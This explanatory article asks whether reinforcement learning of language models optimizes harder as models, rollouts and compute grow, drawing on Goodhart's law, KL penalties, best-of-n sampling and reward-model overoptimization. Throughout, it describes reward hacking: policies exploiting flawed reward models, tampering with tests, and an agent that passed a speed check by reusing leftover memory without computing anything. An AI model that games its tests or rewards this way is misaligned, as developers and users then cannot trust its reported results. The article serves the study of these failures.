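# Does training optimize harder as models and compute grow?

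## What optimization strength means and how it is measured

A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes them in small steps so that the network's outputs score better on a numerical objective. The objective is usually a stand-in for what the designers want. Developers of a chat assistant often train it against a reward model, a second network fitted to people's comparisons of answers, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. Developers of a coding model may use the share of automated tests that its programs pass. The score that training raises is the proxy reward, and what the designers want is the true reward. Researchers call the model being trained a policy because it assigns probabilities to outputs or actions.

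Proxy and true reward can diverge when a search optimizes hard enough, so it matters how hard training optimizes. A common view holds that training is a fairly mild optimizer that stops far short of the strangest high-scoring solutions. Researchers dispute whether that stays true as models get larger, training runs get longer and algorithms get better, partly because "harder" covers several different quantities.

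### Extreme solutions and small steps

Edge instantiation is the tendency of strong optimization to land on extreme solutions that satisfy the stated objective but not the intended one. The Alignment Forum's wiki article *Edge instantiation* gives the example of filling a cauldron with water. Whoever gives the order has about four buckets in mind, but if the objective rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, and the best-scoring plan floods the building. Capping the score at "full" doesn't fully solve the problem, because endless refilling might raise the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the top-scoring plan is still bizarre. The general reason, which the article credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that maximizing some features of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained features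 to extreme values.

This claim is about the maximum. A search that never gets near the maximum may never find the flooded building, and the way training works gives some reason to expect that.

Most training uses gradient descent. At each step the algorithm works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss (a measure of error), and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

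$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the direction of steepest increase and $\eta$ for the step size. The rule uses only the slope at the current point, so a much better solution beyond a region of high loss does not affect the step.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the rewards of its own attempts, adds a further restriction. In simple form, each sampled output $y$ to a prompt $x$ contributes the update

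$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta \, A(x,y) \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that output. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the output scored than some baseline. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, drew 16 attempts (rollouts) for each mathematics problem and used the group's average reward as the baseline. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 15/16 and each failure gets −1/16. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the policy nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about the hardest problems: those that most need new reasoning are the ones that supply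 no signal.

Each step also changes behaviour only slightly. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on how far a single reinforcement learning step can shift the policy's output probabilities. But the size of each step doesn't determine how far training gets, because a run has many steps (about 7,400 in the longest one by Khatri and colleagues) and each starts where the last one ended. An output that was rare at the beginning can become common, and the policy then samples variations of it.

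### Pressure, reach, efficiency and the proxy gap

"Optimization strength" can refer to the pressure training applies, the range of policies it can reach, the reward it gains per unit of compute, or the gap it opens between proxy and true reward. These often rise together, but they don't have to.

Pressure is the number and size of training steps and how far they move the policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) formally defines it for small artificial environments as $\lambda = e^{-\alpha}$. In one version, $\alpha$ is the weight on a term that rewards random behaviour, so pressure approaches 1 as that weight falls to zero. For large models, people more often count steps or measure distance, and the choice of distance matters. Zhu and colleagues compared published models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning had left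 between 36% and 92% of the stored weights unchanged, against roughly 0.6% to 19% for ordinary training on worked examples. Much of this apparent lack of change comes from rounding, since the usual 16-bit number format cannot store very small changes, and most of it disappeared when they raised the step size.

Reach concerns which policies training can find from its starting point. A language model gives nearly every possible text a probability above zero, but *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many correct answers are too improbable to appear in any realistic number of samples. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ per attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-s)^n$. A behaviour with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt therefore has about a 0.16% chance of appearing in 16 rollouts and about a 63% chance in 10,000. The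 same arithmetic applies to an undesirable trick that scores well.

Optimization pressure can make a model much more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. In a study by Wu and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning correctly answered 96% of questions in a hard graph-colouring task on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the model it started from. Given 2,048 attempts per question, both models reached 100%, so the starting model could already solve every question, but rarely on the first attempt.

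Efficiency is the gain in proxy reward for each unit of compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted the reward of their runs with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

In this formula, $C$ is compute, $R_0$ is the starting reward and $A$ is the ceiling (no longer the advantage). $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which half of the gain has been made, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs. The formula separates speed from ceiling. The team's runs climbed faster toward a similar ceiling after it switched to a training pipeline that left processors idle less often. Increasing the numerical precision of the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls speed and ceiling "two frequently conflated objectives". They are easy to conflate partly because most runs end too early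 to tell them apart. As *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, the plateau usually appears only late in training, and several groups therefore fit a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling.

The proxy gap is the difference between the proxy reward that a policy gets and the true reward that it earns. It is the measure closest to the worry about edge instantiation, and it depends on the reward at least as much as on how hard training optimizes. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) shows this with a simulated robot that has to open the middle one of several drawers. One set of policies was trained on scores from Robometer, a reward model that judges camera images, and another on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. Under Robometer, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, and failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9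 points. Under the simulator's record, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Policies trained on rewards without Robometer's flaw ended up about as far from their starting point as the Robometer policies did, but without a clear rise in wrong-drawer failures.

### KL divergence and best-of-n sampling

"As far from their starting point" refers in that comparison to Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, the usual measure of how much a policy's behaviour has changed. For a trained policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_0$ it is

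$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

KL is calculated by sampling outputs from the trained policy, finding how many times likelier training has made each one, and averaging the natural logarithms of those ratios. The result is in nats. Two identical policies have a KL of zero. If the new policy only produces outputs from a set that made up 1 in 1,000 of the old policy's samples, with their relative odds unchanged, the KL is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. This connects KL to the older idea, in the wiki entry *Optimization*, that optimization is a process that moves the world into otherwise improbable states.

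KL is easiest to interpret for best-of-n sampling, which changes no weights at all. One draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. To find its KL, rank all possible outputs by proxy reward and give each a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, whereas the best of n draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. Putting that density into the definition gives $\ln n$ plus $(n-1)$ times the average of $\ln u$, and that average is $-1/n$. Hence

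$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 this comes to about 1.8 nats, for n = 1,000 to about 5.9, and for n = 60,000 to about 10. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds only about four nats, so best-of-n is impractical for applying a lot of optimization.

The formula gives an upper limit on the KL, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved after many papers had treated it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same bound. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n samples, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers. For short answers, it can be far too high. If a model can only output yes or no, each with probability one half, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats,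 however large n becomes.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning, in settings such as summarization, typically reached a KL of around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need 60,000 samples to reach the same KL. The post also warns that "not all nats are equal", so KL does not put all training methods on one scale.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the difference. To avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgments, they used a large reward model to stand in for the true reward (they call its output gold reward) and trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences. A policy trained by reinforcement learning had to move much farther in KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement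 learning and with the logarithm of n in best-of-n. Equal KL therefore doesn't show that a reinforcement learning run optimized as hard as best-of-60,000.

KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimization strength because some changes to a policy increase it without affecting reward. For example, a model might come to prefer one of two interchangeable phrasings. Other changes are tiny but well targeted, and can transform behaviour while increasing KL divergence only slightly.

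In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an extreme version of the well-aimed case, in which the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not very rare. Suppose that one output in a million gets an absurd score of a million. A policy that produces it once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before has an average score near 1,000, at a KL of less than 0.01 nats. They prove that, with such errors, proxy reward can grow without limit while KL shrinks toward zero and true reward stays where it was. However, the reward models they tested appear light-tailed. When they searched for high-scoring strings against one of them, using the best string in 1% of answers would have required a KL of over 13 nats and added only about 0.03 to the average reward. So this probably doesn't happen with present reward models, but the proof shows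 that a low KL does not guarantee that proxy reward has risen only slightly.

Proxy reward, which training directly raises, is the obvious alternative to KL as a measure of optimization strength. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still showed a larger gap between proxy and gold reward early on, then peaked at a higher gold reward. One limitation of this measure is that reward-model scores have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues had to recentre and rescale theirs before comparing proxies.

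### Noise, and failure outside the training range

A proxy gap can have quite different consequences depending on where it comes from. In the harmless version the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random noise. Picking high scorers then means picking partly for quality and partly for luck. Gao and colleagues give the exact split for the case where true reward and noise are both normally distributed. With both averages set to zero, an output with proxy reward $\hat{x}$ has an expected true reward of

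$$\hat{x} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, half of every gain in score is a gain in true reward. The gap between score and true reward widens as training goes on, but true reward keeps rising. If the noise is heavy-tailed, however, Kwa and colleagues show that selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings true reward back down to its starting average.

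Optimizing against a proxy becomes dangerous when the policy leaves the range of outputs on which the proxy was accurate. Suppose that longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data. The reward model may then reward length itself, and a policy trained against it will lengthen its answers well past the point where readers benefit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that a reward model's accuracy on the distribution that produced its training data does not guarantee accuracy on the different distribution that the optimized policy produces. On this new distribution, true reward can fall while proxy reward still rises, which is called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward rise and then fall, and they attribute the fall mainly to this kind of failure.

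Such a downturn is common but not inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues compare it to students who study harder for an exam but start cheating when the incentive is strong enough. They varied the environment, the proxy and the optimization pressure across 30,400 data points, all from small artificial worlds, and found that true reward dropped in 19.3% of cases.

The gap can also widen without a drop in true success. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, true success rose throughout, so the success rate alone would have suggested that training was going well. But the reward model was flawed before training began. Among the starting policy's attempts, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, which suggests a sound reward model. When the failure involved opening the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, close to chance. This error was systematic,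 and the policy could find it without moving away from the kinds of attempts it already made.

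## The view that scale and compute make training optimize harder

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, define optimization power as the effective search space of policies an agent has access to. In their account, model size, training steps, available actions and available observations determine its size. For example, a policy that can adjust a car's acceleration in fine increments can carry out more plans than one limited to coarse values. Similarly, a policy that sees accurate infection counts can react to differences that it would miss with less accurate counts. The definition mostly describes the range of policies available to the agent, although extra training steps also add optimization pressure.

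Developers increase these resources every year, so Pan and colleagues expect reward hacking (getting high proxy reward without doing the intended task) to become more pronounced unless someone takes countermeasures. Others had already reached this conclusion through more abstract arguments.

### The premises

The argument begins with the claim in *Edge instantiation*, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the highest-scoring solutions tend to be extreme. Yudkowsky assumes that a strong maximizer doesn't automatically aim at what people meant, and that human values are too complex to specify in full. He calls the problem "much less severe for nonadvanced agents", which have fewer strategies to choose from. In one of his examples, a system learns to make people smile. At first it can only do this by making them happy, so everything seems fine. Once it can rearrange matter on a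 vast scale, it can produce the most smiles by filling space with microscopic smiling faces.

A second premise is that searching more options makes errors in the score matter more. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a term that Yudkowsky coined, gives an example with five actions worth $10 each and five worth −$20 each. Estimates are typically off by about $2 for the good actions and about $100 for the bad ones. The estimates are unbiased, but the highest of the ten is for a bad action about 90% of the time. That figure would be 38% with one action of each kind and over 99.9% with 20 of each. The article extends the point to gradient methods, which don't compare a list of options but still follow upward errors in the score.

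*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about the size of the policy set. It calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy never reverses the true ranking of any two. If the robot can also clean rooms with some probability, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, half of the time, scores 0.5 on both measures, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

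When all randomized policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. For finite sets of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that meets neither condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) confirms both results, after adding a minor condition that the second one needs. But small and large neural networks both represent infinitely many policies, so this contrast between finite sets and very rich ones gives little reason to expect the larger network to be worse.

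The remaining premise is that scale and compute enlarge the set that training searches. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues by analogy that a viable hack is more likely to exist when an agent is more complex and has more strategies, just as longer programs have more bugs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites Pan and colleagues for the claim that policies can become better at reward hacking. Yudkowsky and Bagiński add in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* that practical ways of producing a powerful agent tend to involve strong and general optimization. If so, developers can't get powerful systems while keeping optimization weak.

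### More parameters

A larger network can represent more policies. A wider network can usually copy a narrower one of the same design by setting its extra weights to zero, and it can also represent policies that the narrower one can't. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a trade-off consistent with this. Confining training to fewer directions in weight space suppressed reward hacking more strongly but could hold back learning. However, the experiment varied how freely the weights could move, not how many there were.

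For a network to learn an extreme policy, gradient descent has to reach it in small steps without getting stuck. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argue that getting stuck becomes less likely as the number of weights grows. Descent can only stop where the slope is zero in every direction. Such a point is a local minimum, with no way down, if the loss curves upward in all directions. If the loss curves downward in even one direction, the point is a saddle, and descent can continue.

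As a rough model, treat each direction's curvature as a coin toss. The chance that all $N$ directions curve upward is

$$2^{-N}$$

which is one in four for two directions, about one in a million for 20, and about one in $10^{301}$ for 1,000. Real curvatures are not independent coin tosses. For random functions of a standard kind (Gaussian ones), physicists had derived a more precise result, which is that the higher the loss at a zero-slope point, the larger the share of directions that lead down. Almost all true local minima therefore have a loss close to the lowest possible. Dauphin and colleagues checked this on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits and on small photographs. They located points where the slope was zero and found the predicted pattern.

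If the pattern holds for large models, taking small steps limits training less than it might seem to, because a route to much lower loss usually exists. But Dauphin and colleagues also stress that the flat plateaus around saddle points can slow descent dramatically, so a run with a limited budget may end on a plateau. A more basic problem for reinforcement learning is that it learns only from sampled outputs. An exploit that never appears in the rollouts adds nothing to the update, even if a path of steadily falling loss leads to it.

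### More rollouts

Training can still come across a rare exploit if it samples enough rollouts. When the probability $p$ per rollout is small, the earlier formula for at least one success in $n$ attempts simplifies to approximately

$$1 - e^{-pn}$$

Only the product $pn$ matters, so making the model ten times more likely to try the exploit has the same effect as running ten times as many rollouts.

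| Rollouts | Exploit tried once in a million rollouts | Exploit tried once in 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 million | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected over 19.3 million rollouts from 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, or about 59,000 per run. If an exploit occurs in one of every million rollouts, a run of that size has about a 6% chance of sampling it, and a run 100 times longer has a chance of over 99%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies similar reasoning to models in use, where a behaviour too rare to appear in any test set can still appear among billions of queries.

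In one respect, the calculation overstates the chance of discovery, because it includes rollouts on tasks that don't contain the loophole. If 1% of tasks contain it, only 100,000 of ten million rollouts are on tasks where it can be found.

A single appearance of an exploit may also change its probability only slightly. Suppose the exploit starts at one in a million rollouts and its probability doubles each time it appears. The first appearance takes a million rollouts on average, and each later one takes half as many as the one before, so the exploit becomes common after about two million. If each appearance raises the probability by only 10%, the total is about 11 million. Updates that favour other behaviour can also make the exploit rarer between appearances. These effects may partly explain why Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per problem brought widespread hacking sooner,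 but that the initial hacking rate alone did not determine when it came.

### More skill

Some exploits are beyond a weak model however often it tries. Sakana AI, an AI company, built an agent to speed up programs for graphics processors. Its checking script ran the original program first, which left the correct answer in memory, and one of the agent's "optimized" programs reused that memory and computed nothing. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, which describes this case, argues that many recent hacks would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024. (The agent was searching for fast programs, so the case shows what an exploit can require, not what training reinforces.)

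A model's skill can matter far more than the number of rollouts. Suppose an exploit takes six steps. A weak model that gets each step right 10% of the time completes the exploit about once in a million attempts, while a model that gets each step right half the time completes it about once in 64. The weak model would need more than 15,000 times as many rollouts to complete the exploit as many times. A more capable model might also work out how the evaluator scores answers and aim for a weakness instead of searching blindly.

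*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that models in one coding environment visibly hacked only at sizes where they could also measurably reason about the evaluator. It also found that safety behaviour could partly suppress hacking in models with this ability, so a model that can carry out an exploit won't necessarily try it, and training can't reinforce an exploit the model never tries. The forum post leaves open whether a hack, once feasible, becomes more frequent as capability increases further.

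### From reachable policies to extreme ones

All three mechanisms enlarge the set of policies that training could reach, but that doesn't mean training ends up at the extreme ones. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path training takes, and a proxy can be hackable in their sense even if training never gets near the pair of policies that the proxy misranks.

The effect of scale depends largely on whether the extreme policy earns more reward. In a coding task scored by automated tests, a correct program and a program that tampers with the tests can both get full marks, so the reward doesn't favor switching from one to the other. Tampering earns more only where honest attempts fail. A rise in success from 99.9% to 99.99%, the kind of gain behind the endless refilling of the cauldron, also barely registers in training with a modest number of rollouts. If a policy succeeds 99.9%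 of the time, every rollout succeeds in about 98% of groups of 16, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. Reward-model scores, by contrast, usually have no natural maximum, so a stranger answer may always score a little higher.

*Goodhart's Curse* acknowledges that nobody has convincingly worked out exactly when the problem arises. When true reward and noise are both normally distributed, for example, true reward keeps rising with the score. The article tentatively suggests that the problem arises when the proxy has many local peaks and the intended solution is at one of the lower ones. A local search that starts near the intended peak might then stay there.

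The argument from high dimensions matters most here. If it applies to rewards, training rarely gets stuck at a peak well below the highest one, because some direction still leads upward. But Dauphin and colleagues tested image classifiers, and a reward landscape with a competent honest policy in one place and an exploit in another might look quite different. The inference that training will reach an exploit because it can therefore seems fairly strong when the exploit clearly outscores what the policy already does and turns up in rollouts, or when a series of small improvements leads to it, but it is weak otherwise.

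### Whether intended solutions get easier to find too

The three mechanisms are not specific to exploits. More weights, more rollouts and more skill should also help a model find the solution its designers wanted. Pan and colleagues also report an Atari game in which larger models steered better and so earned more of both the proxy and the true reward.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often the noise improved a model's score on a task. The share of helpful changes rose steadily with model size. They conclude that good solutions are rare near a small model's weights but so common near a large model's that random guessing can find them. Keeping the best 50 of 5,000 noisy copies and combining their answers by vote mostly matched reinforcement learning.

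Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but disputed the explanation. They added a fixed random bias to the model's scores for possible next words and left its weights unchanged. This raised one model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to the weights raised it to 74.7%. Varied outputs, selection and voting therefore seem to account for most of the improvement. The result doesn't rule out useful solutions near a large model's weights, and the language experiments only used models with up to 7 billion parameters.

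*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that random search succeeds when the region of weights that produces a behaviour is wide. In its tests, the search found an improved version in none of the cases with the narrowest regions and in 17% of those with the widest. An exploit could also have a wide region, so this evidence doesn't favour honest solutions.

Holders of the view can reply that which solution wins depends on the reward. Many training methods subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting policy, equal to KL times a weight $\beta$. The policy that maximizes this combined objective satisfies

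$$\frac{\pi(\text{exploit})}{\pi(\text{honest})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{exploit})}{\pi_0(\text{honest})} \cdot e^{(r_{\text{exploit}} - r_{\text{honest}})/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward of each output. Suppose that the honest answer starts out 10,000 times likelier. If the rewards are equal, it stays 10,000 times likelier. If the exploit scores one point more and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponential factor is about 22,000, and the exploit ends up about twice as likely as the honest answer. A more capable model that starts with odds of 100,000 to one in favour of honesty would still prefer the honest answer by more than four to one, so the objection has some force. But a larger gap in reward or a smaller $\beta$ would overturn that advantage too. The formula describes the optimum, which a real run may not reach.

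Experiments give some support to both sides. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak grader that checked medical answers against a list of criteria. The larger models got better marks from a reference panel of graders. However, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak grader newly credited during training, and that share grew at a comparable rate at all three sizes. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used deliberately exploitable rewards, and warns that more exploration under such rewards can uncover better hacks instead of better solutions. Extra capacity therefore doesn't seem to remove a flaw in the reward, although it can improve the quality of the work.

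### What the view predicts

A test of this view has to hold the reward and the tasks fixed, because a better reward could hide the effect of a stronger optimizer. If the view is right, larger models will then end training with a wider proxy gap, and some will find exploits that smaller models never find. Higher proxy reward alone would not be evidence for the view, since real improvement at the tasks also raises it. A gap that stays constant or shrinks as models grow, even though exploits with higher proxy reward are available, would be evidence against the view.

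This view also predicts that exploits missing from short runs will appear in longer ones, and sooner when each problem gets more rollouts. Better optimizers should have a similar effect to longer runs. Long runs in which the model doesn't exploit a known loophole that earns more reward would be evidence against the view, especially if the model has the skill to do so. If developers block one exploit, a strong optimizer should tend to move to the next-best exploit rather than return to the intended solution, as *Edge instantiation* claims.

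Yudkowsky expects weak systems to look fine, so good behaviour from small models is weaker evidence against the view than it may seem. The view is therefore hard to refute unless its holders say at what scale the trouble should begin. Comparisons across several model sizes or run lengths are more informative, because the view's holders are committed to a direction of change even when they give no threshold.

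## The view that training stays mild at any scale

People who hold the opposing view accept that larger models can do more, including more harmful things, but deny that training pushes them harder toward a reward's extremes. They think scale mainly changes the starting policy, and that what reinforcement learning then does to that policy depends on other things, such as the penalty for moving away from it and the behaviour that appears in rollouts. In an early result that fits this view, Gao and colleagues reported that the size of the policy made almost no difference to how much it overoptimized a reward model.

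### Pretraining has no extreme to reach

Much of the compute used to train a large language model goes into pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on one of its open models, puts the budget for all later training at more than 10% of the pretraining budget, and criticizes the low investment in that stage for other open models.

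Pretraining penalizes overshooting. Suppose a certain word comes next in 30% of similar passages. A model that gives it a probability of 30% has an average loss of 0.61 nats, while one that gives it 99% has a loss of about 3.2. No other probability gives a lower average loss than 30%, so a stronger optimizer gets closer to it. If most of the growth in compute goes into this stage, models can become far more knowledgeable without causing anything like the flooded building in the cauldron example.

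This argument seems right as far as it goes, but it says nothing about reinforcement learning, where a higher score is always better.

### The target that a KL penalty sets

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from reinforcement learning without a penalty. The best policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. This holds even if the reward is perfect. A KL penalty with weight $\beta$ changes the objective to

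$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best policy is now

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

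Putting this into the objective makes $\pi_0$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Dividing the probability of one output under $\pi^*$ by that of another gives the odds formula from the previous section.

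This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the updated belief. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy is the starting model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive gains nine times as much weight as one with a 10% chance. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, as if ten independent judges had all given the same verdict. Because the verdict actually comes from one judge, a weak penalty also amplifies the effect of that judge's mistakes.

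The formula supports the view that training stays mild because it contains neither the size of the network nor the number of training steps. If the starting policy, reward and penalty stay the same, a longer run or a better optimizer can only bring the policy closer to $\pi^*$. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output can be more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times likelier under $\pi^*$ than under the starting policy. For $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, and the KL of $\pi^*$ from the starting policy cannot exceed 10 nats.

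The penalty limits how far training goes, but doesn't necessarily improve its direction. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like early stopping. Gold reward levelled off sooner, but at any given KL it was no higher than without the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL. But a penalty still applies in a run a hundred times longer, while early stopping keeps training mild only if developers keep stopping early.

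### An exploit with odds of one in a million

Suppose the starting policy produces an exploit once in a million outputs, and the exploit earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. With a penalty of 0.1, the exploit's odds rise about 22,000-fold, and it appears in about 2% of outputs. Halving the penalty to 0.05 raises that factor to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and the exploit then appears in about 99.8% of outputs.

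The exploit's probability reaches 50% when the penalty equals the reward advantage divided by $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the exploit's starting probability. In this example, that penalty is about 0.072. It would still be about 0.048 if the exploit were a thousand times rarer, so rarity gives little protection once the penalty is weak. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a penalized optimum gives some probability to every output the starting policy could produce. This guarantee is weak, because with a penalty of 0.05 in the example, all outputs other than the exploit have a combined probability of 0.2%.

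However, the example assumes that no honest attempt earns any reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, honest solutions that pass get the same boost as the exploit. The table shows how often the exploit appears at the optimum if it starts at one in a million and always passes.

| Honest attempts that pass at the start | Exploit's final share, penalty 0.1 | Exploit's final share, penalty 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
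| None | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |

The best argument that training stays mild at any scale may be that larger models solve more tasks honestly. As long as honest attempts pass reasonably often, the exploit stays rare even with a weak penalty. This protection disappears on tasks the model can't solve, or if the exploit scores higher than any honest answer, as can happen with a reward model.

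The table also describes the exact optimum, which a real network may not be able to represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training then selects among imperfect approximations, and that a weak penalty favours whichever passes most often, however far it is from the starting policy. For example, suppose a varied policy passes 95% of the time at a KL of 1 nat, and a repetitive one passes 99% of the time at 6 nats. If the score is the pass rate minus a penalty of 0.1 per nat, the varied policy scores higher, at 0.85 against 0.39. If the penalty is 0.005 per nat, the repetitive policy scores higher, at 0.96 against 0.945.

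### Training with little or no penalty

Current reinforcement learning for reasoning often uses a KL penalty much weaker than 0.05, or none at all. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) reviewed 13 technical reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026. Four of them removed the penalty. TRL, an open-source training library, leaves it out by default. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), on adapting models to specialist fields, also omits it from its main experiments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the penalty but notes that a weak one, or none, can give better results in some domains, such as mathematics.

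Developers have reasons for dropping the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting policy. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length moves far from that policy anyway. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds that the penalty came from training against learned reward models, which were fitted to the reference policy's outputs. If a program can check the answer directly, there is no learned model to mislead. This argument is reasonable when the program compares a number with a known answer, but less so when it runs a test suite, which can have loopholes. The formula applies in the same way to errors in programmed and learned rewards.

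A strong KL penalty also lowers performance. *PrAg-PO* (2026) trained models on mathematics with a penalty of 0.04, which delayed training collapse but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, because the policy stayed too close to its starting point. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which rewarded models for their own confidence, a penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse but did not prevent it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the objective itself, because maximizing average reward always favours it. The KL penalty only counteracts this tendency, so developers have to tune it.

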